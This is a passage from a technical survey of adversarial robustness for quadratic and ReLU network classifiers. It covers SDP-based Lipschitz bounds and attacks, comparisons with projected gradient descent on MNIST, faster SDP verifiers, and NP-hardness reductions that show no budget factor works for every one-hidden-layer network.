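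When the adversary's quadratic part is positive semidefinite, γ = 2 is enough. The rounded point, stretched by 2, gives at least 4 × (2/π)Q, or about 2.5Q. Applying the sign rule to all the variables gives at least 2L, because the quadratic part cannot be negative. The larger of Q and L is at least half of Q + L, so the better of these two points gives at least Q + L.

This case covers only one of the classifier's two labels. Suppose the label is −1 inside an ellipsoid and +1 outside. An adversary who starts inside has to maximize a convex function over the box, which is hard. An adversary who starts outside has to minimize the same function, which convex optimization can do to any chosen accuracy without a budget factor.

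### Lipschitz constants of networks

A bilinear form limits how fast the score of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network can change, so Grothendieck's inequality is useful for certificates even though the score isn't a quadratic polynomial.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit change of its input. If a score is f(x) > 0 and its Lipschitz constant for ℓ∞ changes is at most Λ, no change smaller than f(x)/Λ can bring the score to zero. For a linear classifier, the Lipschitz constant is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and with Λ equal to this sum, f(x)/Λ is exactly r₀.

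A network with one hidden layer outputs a constant plus a weighted sum of units max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ), with output weights vⱼ. A unit is active when wⱼ·x + bⱼ is positive. Wherever the network is differentiable, its gradient is the sum of vⱼwⱼ over the active units. The ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is the largest ℓ1 norm of this gradient over all inputs, so finding it requires knowing which sets of units can be active together.

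Wang and colleagues study a simpler quantity, which they call the formal global Lipschitz constant. It is the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient over all on/off patterns of the units, whether or not any input produces the pattern. It is never smaller than the true constant, so it is safe to use in certificates. The formal constant is the maximum of Σ sᵢaᵢⱼyⱼ, where aᵢⱼ is the i-th entry of vⱼwⱼ, yⱼ = 0 or 1 is the state of unit j, and sᵢ = ±1 is the sign of the i-th entry of the gradient.

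Two steps turn this into the form that Grothendieck's inequality needs. Replacing yⱼ with (1 + tⱼ)/2, where tⱼ is ±1, gives ½Σ sᵢaᵢⱼ(1 + tⱼ). This contains a linear part, which the extra variable τ = ±1 removes:

½ Σ sᵢaᵢⱼ(τ + tⱼ).

If the best solution has τ = −1, reversing all the signs gives an equally good one with τ = 1, so the maximum is unchanged. The linear part is not a problem here because we only need to estimate a maximum, so nothing has to be scaled up. The SDP's value is therefore at most K_G times the formal constant. Computing the formal constant exactly is NP-hard.

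Raghunathan and colleagues had already used an SDP of this kind in 2018, for the certificates that bounded their digit classifier's worst-case error at 35%. They treated it as a heuristic relaxation. Wang and colleagues show that this earlier SDP is essentially the same as their own and therefore has the same guarantee. The SDP certifies at least 1/1.78, or 56%, of the distance that the exact formal constant would certify.

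Wang and colleagues also measured the estimates on ReLU networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. The simplest method multiplies the norms of the layers' weight matrices. LiPopt, by Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, treats the problem as maximizing a polynomial and bounds the maximum with linear programs. For a lower bound, Wang and colleagues computed the gradient at 200,000 random inputs.

| Network | SDP | LiPopt | Product of norms | Largest sampled gradient |
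|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 16 units | 185.18 | 259.44 | 578.54 | 175.24 |
| One hidden layer, 256 units | 425.04 | 1,011.65 | 2,697.38 | 306.98 |
| 8 layers, 64 units per hidden layer | 8,327.2 | Not feasible | 82,370,000 | 1,130.6 |

With 16 units, trying every on/off pattern gave a formal constant of 175.24. The SDP's value is 5.7% higher, far below the 78% that the guarantee allows. The sampled gradients also reached 175.24, so the true and formal constants agree for this network. With 256 units, the SDP's value is at most 1.39 times the true constant. The SDP took 71 seconds and LiPopt took 2,690 seconds, though the two programs used different solvers.

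Higher-degree polynomials can make LiPopt more accurate, but the running time rises steeply. For a network with only eight hidden units, using the next degree would have taken at least 200 hours. Wang and colleagues also object that polynomial optimization is too general a framework, because it includes problems that have no constant-factor approximation and so hides the bilinear structure that makes this problem easier.

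### Other norms

For an ℓ2 budget, the formal constant is the largest ℓ2 norm of the gradient over all on/off patterns. The squared norm is a positive semidefinite quadratic form, so the SDP bound is at most π/2 times the squared constant. Taking square roots gives a factor of √(π/2), or about 1.25, for the constant.

LipSDP (Fazlyab et al., 2019) reaches the same bound differently. It follows the difference between two inputs through the network. If the input of a ReLU unit changes by e, its output changes by some d between 0 and e, so d(d − e) ≤ 0. LipSDP multiplies each of these inequalities by a nonnegative weight, adds them up and searches for the weights that prove the smallest bound on the Lipschitz constant. Wang and colleagues prove that, with one hidden layer, LipSDP is the dual of their SDP for ℓ2.

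The inequalities extend to more layers, and Wang and colleagues used this to obtain the ℓ∞ value for the 8-layer network in the table. That value is about 10,000 times smaller than the product of norms but more than seven times the largest sampled gradient, and no approximation factor limits how much of this gap is overestimation. Pauli and coauthors found that a variant of LipSDP meant to be more precise can return a value too low to be a valid bound.

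For ℓp budgets with p strictly between 1 and 2, the gradient's size is an ℓq norm with q greater than 2. Wang and colleagues warn that even the formal constant of a network with one hidden layer can then be much harder to estimate. *Some Applications and Limitations of Convex Optimization Hierarchies* (2025) collects results on matrix norms showing that, for these q, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the corresponding norm within a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)), for any ε > 0, unless NP has randomized quasi-polynomial algorithms. The problem is easy again at p = 1, where the formal constant is the steepest possible slope in a single feature. For each feature and direction, the worst pattern switches on exactly the units that push the score that way.

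### A good Lipschitz estimate can be a poor estimate of r₀

The factor K_G relates the SDP's value to the formal Lipschitz constant, but it doesn't relate the certified distance to r₀. Three small networks with a single input feature show how much the certified distance and r₀ can differ.

The formal Lipschitz constant can exceed the true one by any factor. The network 1 + max(0, x) − max(0, x) always outputs 1, so its true constant is 0 and it has no adversarial examples. Its formal constant is 1, because the calculation treats the two identical units as if one could be active without the other. The certificate at the origin therefore extends only to distance 1.

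Even the exact Lipschitz constant can be misleading, because the steepest part of the function may be far from the input. Let

f(x) = 1 − 100·max(0, x − 1).

The score is 1 from the origin to x = 1, then falls to zero at x = 1.01, so r₀ is 1.01. The Lipschitz constant is 100, so the certified distance is only 0.01. Increasing the Lipschitz constant can make the ratio of r₀ to the certified distance arbitrarily large.

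A local Lipschitz constant, which measures only the steepest slope inside the box, solves this problem. The function above is flat in a box of radius 0.5 around the origin, so its local constant there is 0, which certifies the whole box. But a local constant still does not depend on the direction of the slope. The network 1 + 100·max(0, x) + 100·max(0, −x) computes 1 + 100|x|, which is positive everywhere, so no attack exists at any distance. Its local constant is 100 in every box around the origin, so the certificate again reaches only 0.01.

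A failed Lipschitz certificate therefore doesn't imply that an attack exists within a constant multiple of the budget. An algorithm for the relaxed problem must also find attacks, and the signs from rounding this SDP describe a steep on/off pattern rather than an input that flips the label.

### Two hidden layers

For deeper networks, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate even the true Lipschitz constant within a constant factor, unless P = NP. Wang and colleagues cite Jordan and Dimakis (2020) for this result, which concerns the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of ReLU networks. A construction from graphs shows that the problem is already NP-hard with two hidden layers.

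An independent set in a graph is a set of points with no edges between them. Approximating the size of the largest one within any constant factor is NP-hard. For a graph with n points, build a network with two inputs, xᵢ and yᵢ, for each point. The first hidden layer provides

Xᵢ = max(0, xᵢ) and Yᵢ = max(0, yᵢ) − max(0, yᵢ − 1).

Yᵢ equals yᵢ between 0 and 1 and is constant outside that range. The second hidden layer has one unit per point,

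hᵢ = max(0, Yᵢ − 1 + (Xᵢ − the sum of Xⱼ over the neighbours j of i)/n²),

and the network outputs the sum of all the hᵢ.

Since Yᵢ is at most 1, unit i can be active only if Xᵢ is larger than the X of each of its neighbours. Two neighbours can't both satisfy this, so the active units always form an independent set. Each active unit contributes at most 1 to the ℓ1 norm of the gradient through its yᵢ. All the x's together add at most 1 because of the division by n². The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most α + 1, where α is the size of the largest independent set.

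The Lipschitz constant is also at least α. If xᵢ is n² for the points of a largest independent set and −1 for the others, and every yᵢ is ½, then exactly the units for points in the set are active, and each has slope 1 in its yᵢ. Since α + 1 is at most 2α, an algorithm that estimated the Lipschitz constant within a factor C would estimate α within a factor 2C.

The formal constant does not reflect this structure, because it is computed as if neighbouring units could be active together. It is at least n for every graph, even when every pair of points shares an edge. In that case the largest independent set is a single point, and the true Lipschitz constant is at most 2.

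## The semidefinite attack on networks with one hidden layer

A failed Lipschitz certificate doesn't provide an attack. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Awasthi and colleagues formulated the attacker's problem directly and adapted to it their semidefinite program for quadratic classifiers. The method can produce both certificates and attacks, but unlike the quadratic version, it has no budget factor that holds for every network.

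### From ReLU units to a bilinear term

The network's score f(x) is a constant plus the sum of the terms vⱼ·max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ). Let s be the label of the input x, either +1 or −1. The adversary has to make h(z) = −s·f(x + z) positive. Each ReLU unit splits into an absolute value and a linear part:

max(0, t) = ½(|t| + t).

The linear parts of all the units add up to one linear function of z. How the absolute values enter h depends on the output weights. If −s·vⱼ is positive, a larger output from unit j raises h, so the unit helps the adversary. If −s·vⱼ is negative, the unit hinders the adversary. Let the rows of a matrix A be the vectors ½|vⱼ|wⱼ of the helping units, and let the rows of B be the same vectors for the hindering units. The vectors α and β hold the corresponding values ½|vⱼ|(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) at the unchanged input. Then

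h(z) = ‖α + Az‖₁ − ‖β + Bz‖₁ + cᵀz + c₀.

(The printed proof omits the factor −s from the linear part, which gives that part the wrong sign when the label is +1.)

The hindering units are easy to handle because −|t| is concave, and maximizing a concave function over a box is a convex problem. Without helping units, the problem is a linear program. The helping units make it hard because the adversary can make |t| large by pushing t either far above zero or far below it, and the best choices for different units can conflict.

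A new variable yⱼ between −1 and 1 represents this decision, since |t| is the largest value of yⱼt over that range. This gives

h(z) = max over y of [ yᵀAz + αᵀy + cᵀz − ‖β + Bz‖₁ + c₀ ].

The term yᵀAz is a bilinear form, as in Grothendieck's inequality. If there are no hindering units, the expression in brackets is a quadratic polynomial in y and z. The algorithm for quadratic classifiers could maximize this polynomial if both y and z were allowed to exceed their box constraints.

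The relaxed problem allows only z to exceed its limit δ, by a factor of γ. Each yⱼ must stay between −1 and 1, because otherwise yⱼt could be larger than |t|, and the expression in brackets could be positive although the network's label stays the same. Awasthi and colleagues show that any algorithm solves the relaxed problem for these networks if it meets one condition: whenever h is positive somewhere within δ, the algorithm must find a ẑ within γδ and a ŷ within 1 that make the expression positive.

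### A network with two hidden units

Take the network

f(x) = 1 − 2·max(0, x₁) + 2·max(0, x₁ + 0.1x₂)

at the origin, where the score is 1 and the label is +1. The first unit has a negative output weight and helps the adversary, while the second hinders. Splitting both units gives

h(z) = |z₁| − |z₁ + 0.1z₂| − 0.1z₂ − 1.

The two units almost cancel. Their inputs differ by 0.1z₂, so their outputs differ by at most 0.1δ within the budget, and h is at most 0.2δ − 1. The change (δ, −δ) attains this bound, which reaches zero at δ = 5, so the exact radius is 5.

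### The semidefinite program and its two scales

As before, the SDP replaces each zᵢ with a vector uᵢ and the number 1 with a unit vector u₀. It also replaces each yⱼ with a vector pⱼ:

- maximize Σ Aⱼᵢ⟨pⱼ, uᵢ⟩ + Σ αⱼ⟨pⱼ, u₀⟩ + Σ cᵢ⟨uᵢ, u₀⟩ − Σ rⱼ + c₀
- subject to ‖uᵢ‖ ≤ δ, ‖pⱼ‖ ≤ 1, ‖u₀‖ = 1 and rⱼ ≥ |βⱼ + Σ Bⱼᵢ⟨uᵢ, u₀⟩|

A negative maximum again certifies the input. If the maximum is positive, the algorithm draws a Gaussian vector ζ and rounds with two different scales:

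- ẑᵢ = ⟨uᵢ, u₀⟩ + (1/ε)⟨uᵢ⊥, ζ⟩
- ŷⱼ = ⟨pⱼ, u₀⟩ + ε⟨pⱼ⊥, ζ⟩

Here ε is of order 1/√(log m), where m is the number of helping units.

With ε = 1, this would be the rounding for quadratic classifiers. The largest of m Gaussian numbers is typically around √(2 ln m), which is 3.7 for 1,024 units, so many of the ŷⱼ could then be far outside their range. The algorithm multiplies the random part of ŷ by ε to bring them back. This alone would also shrink the random part of yᵀAz, so the algorithm divides the random part of ẑ by ε. The two factors cancel in every product, and the average of ŷⱼẑᵢ is still ⟨pⱼ, uᵢ⟩. The linear terms also keep their averages, because the algorithm leaves the fixed parts ⟨uᵢ, u₀⟩ and ⟨pⱼ, u₀⟩ unscaled.

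The drawback is a larger perturbation. If ξᵢ is the standard Gaussian used to compute ẑᵢ, then |ẑᵢ| is at most δ√(1 + ξᵢ²/ε²). With 784 features and 1,024 helping units, the largest |ξᵢ| is around 3.65 and 1/ε is about 3.7, so the perturbation can be about 13.6 times the budget, compared with close to 4 times for a quadratic classifier.

### Where the proof stops

For quadratic classifiers, the rounded point matched the SDP's value on average. This argument fails with hindering units because the penalty rⱼ depends only on the fixed parts of the uᵢ, while the actual penalty |βⱼ + Σ Bⱼᵢẑᵢ| also depends on the random parts, which the algorithm has scaled by 1/ε.

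In the two-unit network, for example, the SDP's best solution sets u₂ = −δu₀ and gives u₁ length δ but a fixed part of only 0.1δ. The two fixed parts cancel inside the hindering unit, so r is zero. The vector p points along u₁ and contributes δ. The SDP's value is therefore 1.1δ − 1, while the true maximum is 0.2δ − 1.

At δ = 1, the SDP's value is 0.1, so there is no certificate. Rounding gives ẑ₂ = −1 in every draw, because u₂ has no random part. Whatever ẑ₁ turns out to be, h is then at most −0.8, and no draw flips the label for any choice of ε. The outcomes at other budgets are:

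| Budget δ | SDP's value | True maximum of h | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.45 | −0.9 | Certificate |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.8 | Neither certificate nor attack |
| 4 | 3.4 | −0.2 | Neither certificate nor attack |
| 6 | 5.6 | 0.2 | Attack |

At δ = 6, the fixed parts alone give the point (0.6, −6), which flips the label and lies within the budget. Between 0.91 and 5, the method neither finds an attack nor certifies robustness. Replacing the weight 0.1 with a smaller number κ makes this range as wide as desired, because the exact radius is 1/(2κ) and the SDP certifies only up to 1/(1 + κ). So no fixed γ allows this SDP to solve the relaxed problem for all networks. The next section shows that for some networks no other efficient algorithm can solve it either, unless P = NP.

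A second problem is that ŷⱼ can exceed 1 when its fixed part is close to 1, even if its random part is small. With a fixed part of 0.98, ε = 0.27 and a Gaussian draw of 1, ŷⱼ is about 1.03. The proof needs ŷ within its range to conclude that the label flips. A value outside the range doesn't affect the validity of an attack, since the attacker runs the network on x + ẑ and never uses ŷ.

Awasthi and colleagues say that a guarantee holds "under certain regularity conditions about the SDP solution", but they don't state those conditions. They call this unsatisfactory because the conditions concern the solution to a particular instance, not a property of the network that one could check in advance. A conference reviewer of their draft described a result that requires a constraint on either the last layer or the SDP solution. In that result, the factor was about √(log n)/m for a margin m, and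 the certificate excluded only adversarial examples that cross the decision boundary by more than m.

Some cases are favourable. If every vector lies along u₀, there is no random part and the rounded point is a best attack within δ. If a hindering unit's input keeps the same sign in all draws, its absolute value is linear over them and the average penalty equals rⱼ. This second condition fails in the two-unit network at δ = 1, where the hindering unit's input has a fixed part of zero, so its sign changes in half of the draws. Dutta (2020), one of the three authors, says in the doctoral thesis *Learning under Adversarial Resilience* that the attack provably works under a natural condition on the SDP solution, and that experiments show this condition holds in practice. The thesis's experimental section reports how often the attack succeeded, which is only indirect evidence for such a condition.

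### Projected gradient descent

Awasthi and colleagues compared their attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), which they took from Aleksander Madry and colleagues. PGD repeats the one-step attack FGSM in small steps. Each step computes the gradient of the network's loss, moves every feature slightly in the direction that increases the loss, and clips any feature that has left the box back to its edge. Attackers usually start PGD from a random point in the box and may restart it several times.

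PGD is fast even on large networks because each step takes little more computation than running the network, but it can get stuck where the gradient is zero or follow the gradient to a poor local maximum. In the two-unit network with δ = 6, both units are off at the point (−1, 0), so the gradient is zero and PGD stays there. At (1, 0) both units are on, and PGD follows the gradient down to z₂ = −6, where the label flips. With small steps, PGD succeeds from starting points with positive z₁ and fails from those with negative z₁, so a single random start fails half the time, whereas the SDP doesn't depend on a starting point.

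### The 2019 experiment on handwritten digits

The test network had 784 inputs, 1,024 hidden units and ten outputs, one per digit. The SDP for one image and one rival digit had 1,809 vectors and took about 200 seconds on a four-core desktop computer. To save time, Awasthi and colleagues tried only the digit with the second-highest score as the rival, so they could have missed attacks that used the other eight.

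They trained the network with Madry's method, which uses PGD attacks during training, for a limit of 0.3 per pixel. It labelled 82.32% of the unaltered test images correctly and 31.7% under attack. They then split the test images by whether PGD had succeeded on them and ran the SDP attack on samples from both groups.

To keep the rounded perturbations within the limit, they solved the SDP with the budget of 0.021. This is 7% of the limit, so rounding can enlarge the perturbation by a factor of about 14 without exceeding it. The estimate of 13.6 above would suggest almost the same fraction. However, they describe the fraction as a hyperparameter, and they used 20% in a second test with a limit of 0.01.

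| Limit per pixel | Budget in the SDP | SDP success where PGD succeeded | SDP success where PGD failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.021 | 297 of 300 | 244 of 800 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 138 of 138 | 45 of 100 |

The samples at the limit of 0.3 were six random batches of 50 images and eight of 100, and the success rate varied little between batches. If the 800 images are typical, running both attacks would lower the network's accuracy under attack from 31.7% to about 22%.

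At the limit of 0.01, PGD succeeded on only 138 test images, and the SDP attack succeeded on all of them. Awasthi and colleagues chose the other 100 images from PGD's failures, taking those with the smallest difference between the two highest scores. These should be the easiest to attack, so the 45% success rate doesn't apply to PGD's failures in general.

The perturbations also looked different. The SDP attack often changed a few well-chosen areas of the image, while PGD's changes were more spread out.

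Every success in the table is a real adversarial example, so the experiment proves that this PGD run missed many attacks. It is weaker evidence that the SDP attack is better than PGD in general. Awasthi and colleagues tested a single shallow network, which they had trained to resist PGD. Raghunathan and colleagues had warned that such training can favour points where the attack used in training works badly, which gives a different attack an advantage there. Awasthi and colleagues also don't report how many steps or restarts PGD used, and more of either might have found some of the missing attacks. Gradient methods usually work well when the score is close to linear, as it should be here because a change of 0.01 per pixel switches few hidden units on or off.

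A second reviewer of the paper by Awasthi and colleagues asked for a comparison with exact verification methods, which are slower than PGD but usually find more attacks. The comparison would also have shown how many attacks both PGD and the semidefinite attack missed. Dutta's thesis, a year later, reports the same results without new runs.

### Certificates that nobody counted

The experiment includes no certificates. At a budget of 0.021, a negative SDP value would have certified an image only up to that distance, not up to the limit of 0.3.

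Awasthi and colleagues nevertheless expected better certificates than those from the earlier SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues, because the earlier SDP bounds a Lipschitz constant of the whole network and doesn't depend on the input, while theirs uses the state of each unit at x. The two-unit network supports this expectation. Its formal Lipschitz constant is 2.2, so the earlier SDP certifies the origin up to at most 1/2.2, or 0.45, while the newer one certifies it up to 0.91.

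A stronger competitor already existed. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018) also takes the input into account. It describes a ReLU unit with input t and output a by three conditions:

- a(a − t) = 0
- a ≥ t
- a ≥ 0

The first condition makes a equal to either 0 or t, and the other two select the larger. All three are linear or quadratic, so they can go directly into an SDP.

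The two SDPs give the same bound for one hidden layer when they use the same box for the input. If we replace t and a with vectors, the first condition puts a on the sphere that has t as a diameter. The largest component of a along u₀ is then ½(t₀ + ‖t‖), where t₀ is the component of t along u₀, and the smallest that satisfies the other two conditions is max(0, t₀). A helping unit takes the largest value and a hindering unit the smallest. Splitting the ReLU into ½(|t| + t) gives the same two values, because the best unit vector p turns |t| into ‖t‖ and the penalty r turns it into |t₀|. The new SDP's certificates are therefore no better than those of the 2018 relaxation, which also extends to several hidden layers.

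### Faster solvers and larger networks

Awasthi and colleagues tested about 1,300 images at 200 seconds each, which took roughly three days of computing. Attacking all 10,000 MNIST test images, with each of the nine other digits as a target, would have taken about 208 days on the same desktop. Dutta calls the SDP's speed the bottleneck and lists a faster attack as an open problem.

General-purpose solvers have since become much faster. The older interior-point methods solve a large system of equations at every step, and Hart notes that this system grows with the number of constraints. First-order methods use only gradients. According to *cuHALLaR* (2025), they suit graphics processors because most of their work is multiplying sparse matrices by vectors, which these processors do in parallel.

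Giving each vector in the SDP only a few coordinates reduces the computation further. This is the Burer–Monteiro method, which the second reviewer suggested for the attack in 2019. *Accelerating Low-Rank Factorization-Based Semidefinite Programming Algorithms on GPU* (2024) applies it to maximum-cut problems whose matrices have ten million rows and columns. Each took between 10 seconds and a minute on a single graphics processor, whereas earlier solvers needed at least dozens of hours on ordinary processors.

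The SDP from the 2019 experiment is tiny by comparison. Standard results on low-rank solutions imply that fewer than 100 coordinates per vector are enough for its 1,809 vectors. A gradient step then takes a few hundred million arithmetic operations, so thousands of steps would probably take seconds on a graphics processor. A certificate still needs a valid dual bound, but the attack can use an inexact solution, because any vectors can be rounded and the result run through the network to check whether it is an adversarial example.

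Research on SDPs for networks has concentrated on certificates for deeper networks, where each unit adds constraints. A standard verifier solves one SDP per rival label. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, combine all the rival labels in one SDP. They add a variable for each rival label that is 1 if the worst attack leads to that label and 0 otherwise, then relax these variables along with the others. They also remove units that stay on or off throughout the box, because those units are linear there.

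They compared their verifier with three that treat each label separately. One of the three took 6,717 seconds per image on the first network below and 48,817 on the second, and its solver failed on the third, so the table omits it. Of the other two, the one in the last column adds inequalities to tighten the bound. The entries give the number of correctly labelled images each verifier certified and its average time per image on a 64-core machine. The first two networks classify MNIST digits, and the third sorts small colour photographs into 100 classes.

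| Network | ℓ∞ budget | One SDP for all labels | One SDP per label | One SDP per label, extra inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×100 | 0.026 | 25 of 96; 5,896 s | 41 of 96; 559 s | 41 of 96; 3,699 s |
| 9×200 | 0.015 | 71 of 100; 5,054 s | 56 of 100; 906 s | 56 of 100; 12,184 s |
| 100 classes | 0.001 | 121 of 139; 2,091 s | 72,136 s for a single image | 92,776 s for a single image |

The combined SDP makes problems with 100 classes feasible, but on the smallest network it is ten times slower than the fastest alternative and certifies fewer images. Its best time is more than half an hour per image. Boyer and colleagues still say computation time is the bottleneck for large networks.

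Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, put the practical limit for conventional SDP verifiers at about 10,000 units, because the running time grows roughly with the cube of the network's size. Their method avoids solving a large SDP. It passes linear upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer, and tightens them with a formula derived by solving a small SDP analytically. This adds one parameter per layer, compared with n² for a conventional SDP on a layer of n units.

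On a network with 65,000 units and an ℓ2 budget, their method certified 63.5% of the test images at 73 seconds each. The best of three verifiers that use linear bounds without the SDP formula certified 6.0%. Ordinary linear bounds effectively enclose the ℓ2 ball in a box whose corners are √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface. An ℓ∞ budget already defines a box, so this improvement isn't available for the attacks in the 2019 experiment.

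## ReLU networks for which no budget factor is enough

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm has a budget factor that holds for every ReLU network with one hidden layer. The proofs encode a hard problem about sets or graphs in a network, as the maximum-cut construction did for quadratic classifiers. To rule out a budget factor γ, the encoding must also keep the nearest adversarial example out of the gap zone, so that it lies either within δ or beyond γδ. The relaxed problem then has only one correct answer, which solves the hard problem.

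### Set cover and the ℓ1 distance

The set-cover problem is to find the smallest number of sets from a given list that together contain every element. Let n be the number of elements and d the number of sets. A greedy algorithm, which keeps adding the set with the most uncovered elements, uses at most about ln n times as many sets as necessary. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where o(1) is a term that goes to zero as n grows. Weng and colleagues extended this limit to adversarial attacks.

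Their network has one input per set, and the attack starts at the origin. Raising input uⱼ from 0 to 1 means choosing set j, so the ℓ1 norm of the change is the number of chosen sets. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, one hidden unit per element is enough to check the cover. For element i, let

vᵢ = 1 − max(0, 1 − the sum of uⱼ over the sets j that contain i).

The value vᵢ is 1 if some chosen set contains element i and 0 otherwise. The network outputs max(0, v₁ + … + vₙ − n + 1), which is positive only when the chosen sets cover every element.

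One example has five elements and the sets S₁ = {1, 2, 3}, S₂ = {3, 4}, S₃ = {4, 5} and S₄ = {2, 5}. No single set contains all five elements, but S₁ and S₃ together do, so the change (1, 0, 1, 0) raises the output to 1. Real-valued inputs would let the adversary choose part of a set, which the covering problem does not allow. The change (1, 0, 0.6, 0) chooses 0.6 of S₃, which leaves elements 4 and 5 each 0.4 short of being covered and gives an output of 0.2.

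To prevent this, Weng and colleagues require each chosen input to pass a threshold close to 1. The network first computes

tⱼ = max(0, uⱼ − 1 + 1/d) − max(0, 1/d − uⱼ),

which is positive only if uⱼ exceeds 1 − 1/d. For each element, it then takes the largest tⱼ among the sets that contain the element, and it outputs the smallest of these n maxima. ReLU units can do this because max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a). The output is −1/d at the origin, and the label flips when the output becomes positive. For the four sets above, 1/d is 0.25:

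| Change | ℓ1 norm | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.25 | Flips |
| (0.76, 0, 0.76, 0) | 1.52 | 0.01 | Flips |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | −0.25 | Stays, because no chosen set contains element 5 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0 | Stays, because no input passes the threshold |

Every adversarial example must raise all the inputs of some cover above 1 − 1/d. If the smallest cover has k sets, the exact ℓ1 radius is therefore k(1 − 1/d), which is 1.5 in the example. An algorithm with budget factor γ would approximate k to within a factor of about γ, so γ cannot be as small as (1 − o(1)) ln n unless P = NP.

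Weng and colleagues state the theorem for a network with n neurons. In their proof, however, n counts only the elements, and the network needs more neurons for the thresholds, maxima and minima. If n counts all the neurons, the limit is still logarithmic but has a smaller constant. They also derive a lower bound on the running time, assuming the exponential time hypothesis described in the first section.

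The limit depends on the norm. Under ℓ∞, the adversary can choose every set without increasing the perturbation's norm, so the exact radius is 1 − 1/d whatever the sets are. Under ℓ2, the radius is √k(1 − 1/d), which lowers the limit to about √(ln n). Even under ℓ1, the greedy algorithm finds an attack on these networks that is at most about ln n times as large as the smallest one, so ruling out larger factors requires a different kind of network.

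### Clipping the input

Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, puts extra layers in front of a network to translate robustness questions from one norm to another. These layers move inputs from outside the budget region into it and leave all other inputs unchanged. Wurm uses them for exact verification, but they also have a consequence for budget factors, derived below.

For an ℓ∞ budget around the origin, one layer with two units per input is enough:

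clip(z) = max(0, z + δ) − max(0, z − δ) − δ.

This returns z if z is between −δ and δ, and the nearer endpoint otherwise. The extended network therefore has the same output as the original network inside the box, and at any point outside, it has the output that the original network has at some point of the box. So if the original network has no adversarial example within δ, the extended network has none at any distance. An algorithm that solves the relaxed problem for the extended network, with any γ, therefore solves the exact problem for the original network, which is NP-hard.

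Clipping adds a hidden layer, so the extended network has at least two. A network with a single hidden layer needs a separate construction.

### One hidden layer: positive and negative edges

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, use a variant of maximum cut in which each edge has a whole-number weight that can be positive or negative. The question is whether some division of the points into two groups gives the edges between the groups a positive total weight. They prove that this problem is NP-complete. Their network has one input per point and two hidden units per edge:

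φ(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ [max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) + max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ)] = Σ wᵢⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ|.

If x is 1 on one group of points and 0 on the other, φ(x) is the weight of the cut between them. For any x, each threshold s defines a cut between the points with xᵢ > s and the rest. The edge between i and j crosses this cut for a range of thresholds of length |xᵢ − xⱼ|, so φ(x) is the integral of the cut's weight over all thresholds. Therefore, if no cut has positive weight, φ is never positive.

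Because the network has no constant terms, halving the input halves the output. So if the network has a positive output anywhere, it has one arbitrarily close to the origin. From this, Froese, Grillo and Skutella conclude that verification is hard on every set of inputs that contains an open set, so the difficulty does not come from the choice of region. The result does not quite extend to budgets, because the origin lies exactly on the decision boundary, where the exact radius can be zero.

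Adding a constant to the score moves the origin off the decision boundary and extends the argument to any finite γ. This step is again derived from the published construction. Let the score be g(x) = ½ − φ(x), which is ½ at the origin. If some cut has positive weight, that weight is at least 1, and changing the inputs to +½ on one group and −½ on the other lowers the score to −½ or less. If no cut has positive weight, the score is at least ½ everywhere, so no adversarial example exists at any distance. With δ = ½ and any finite γ, an algorithm for the relaxed problem would have to return an attack in the first case and a certificate in the second, so it would decide whether a cut with positive weight exists.

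For example, suppose three points are joined by edges with weight 2 between points 1 and 2, −1 between points 2 and 3, and −2 between points 1 and 3. Separating point 2 from the others gives a cut of weight 2 − 1 = 1, so the change (−½, ½, −½) flips the label, and the exact radius is ¼. If the weight between points 1 and 2 is 1 instead of 2, no cut has positive weight, and the exact radius is infinite.

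In this network, edges of positive weight correspond to the helping units of the previous section, and edges of negative weight correspond to the hindering units. If all the weights are positive, the problem is maximum cut again. Since doubling the input doubles φ, the Goemans–Williamson algorithm then gives a budget factor of 1/0.87857, or about 1.14. A finite factor is therefore impossible here because of the hindering units, which are also why the proof for the semidefinite attack failed.

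### One hidden layer and few inputs: the clique construction

The cut network has one input for every point of the graph. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, encode an NP-hard problem with far fewer inputs. Each point of a graph has one of k colours, and the problem is to decide whether one point of each colour can be chosen so that every two chosen points share an edge. Such a selection is called a k-coloured clique. Their network has one input per colour, whose value indicates which point of that colour to choose.

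Each point first receives a whole number. These numbers form a Sidon set, which means that all sums of two of them are different. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13 have this property, but 1, 2, 3 and 4 do not, because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3. The network then adds up two kinds of terms:

- **Node spikes.** The term for a colour depends only on that colour's input. It rises to 1 at the number of each point of that colour and is 0 at distances of ⅛ or more from all of them.
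- **Edge stripes.** The term for a pair of colours depends on the sum of their two inputs. For each edge between the two colours, it rises to 1 where this sum equals the sum of the endpoints' numbers. It is 0 at distances of ¼ or more from all these values.

A spike at the number ω takes three hidden units:

max(0, 8(x − ω) + 1) − max(0, 16(x − ω)) + max(0, 8(x − ω) − 1).

The stripes have the same form, so the whole network has three hidden units for each point and each edge. Its output f is at most T = k + k(k − 1)/2, one for each colour and one for each pair of colours.

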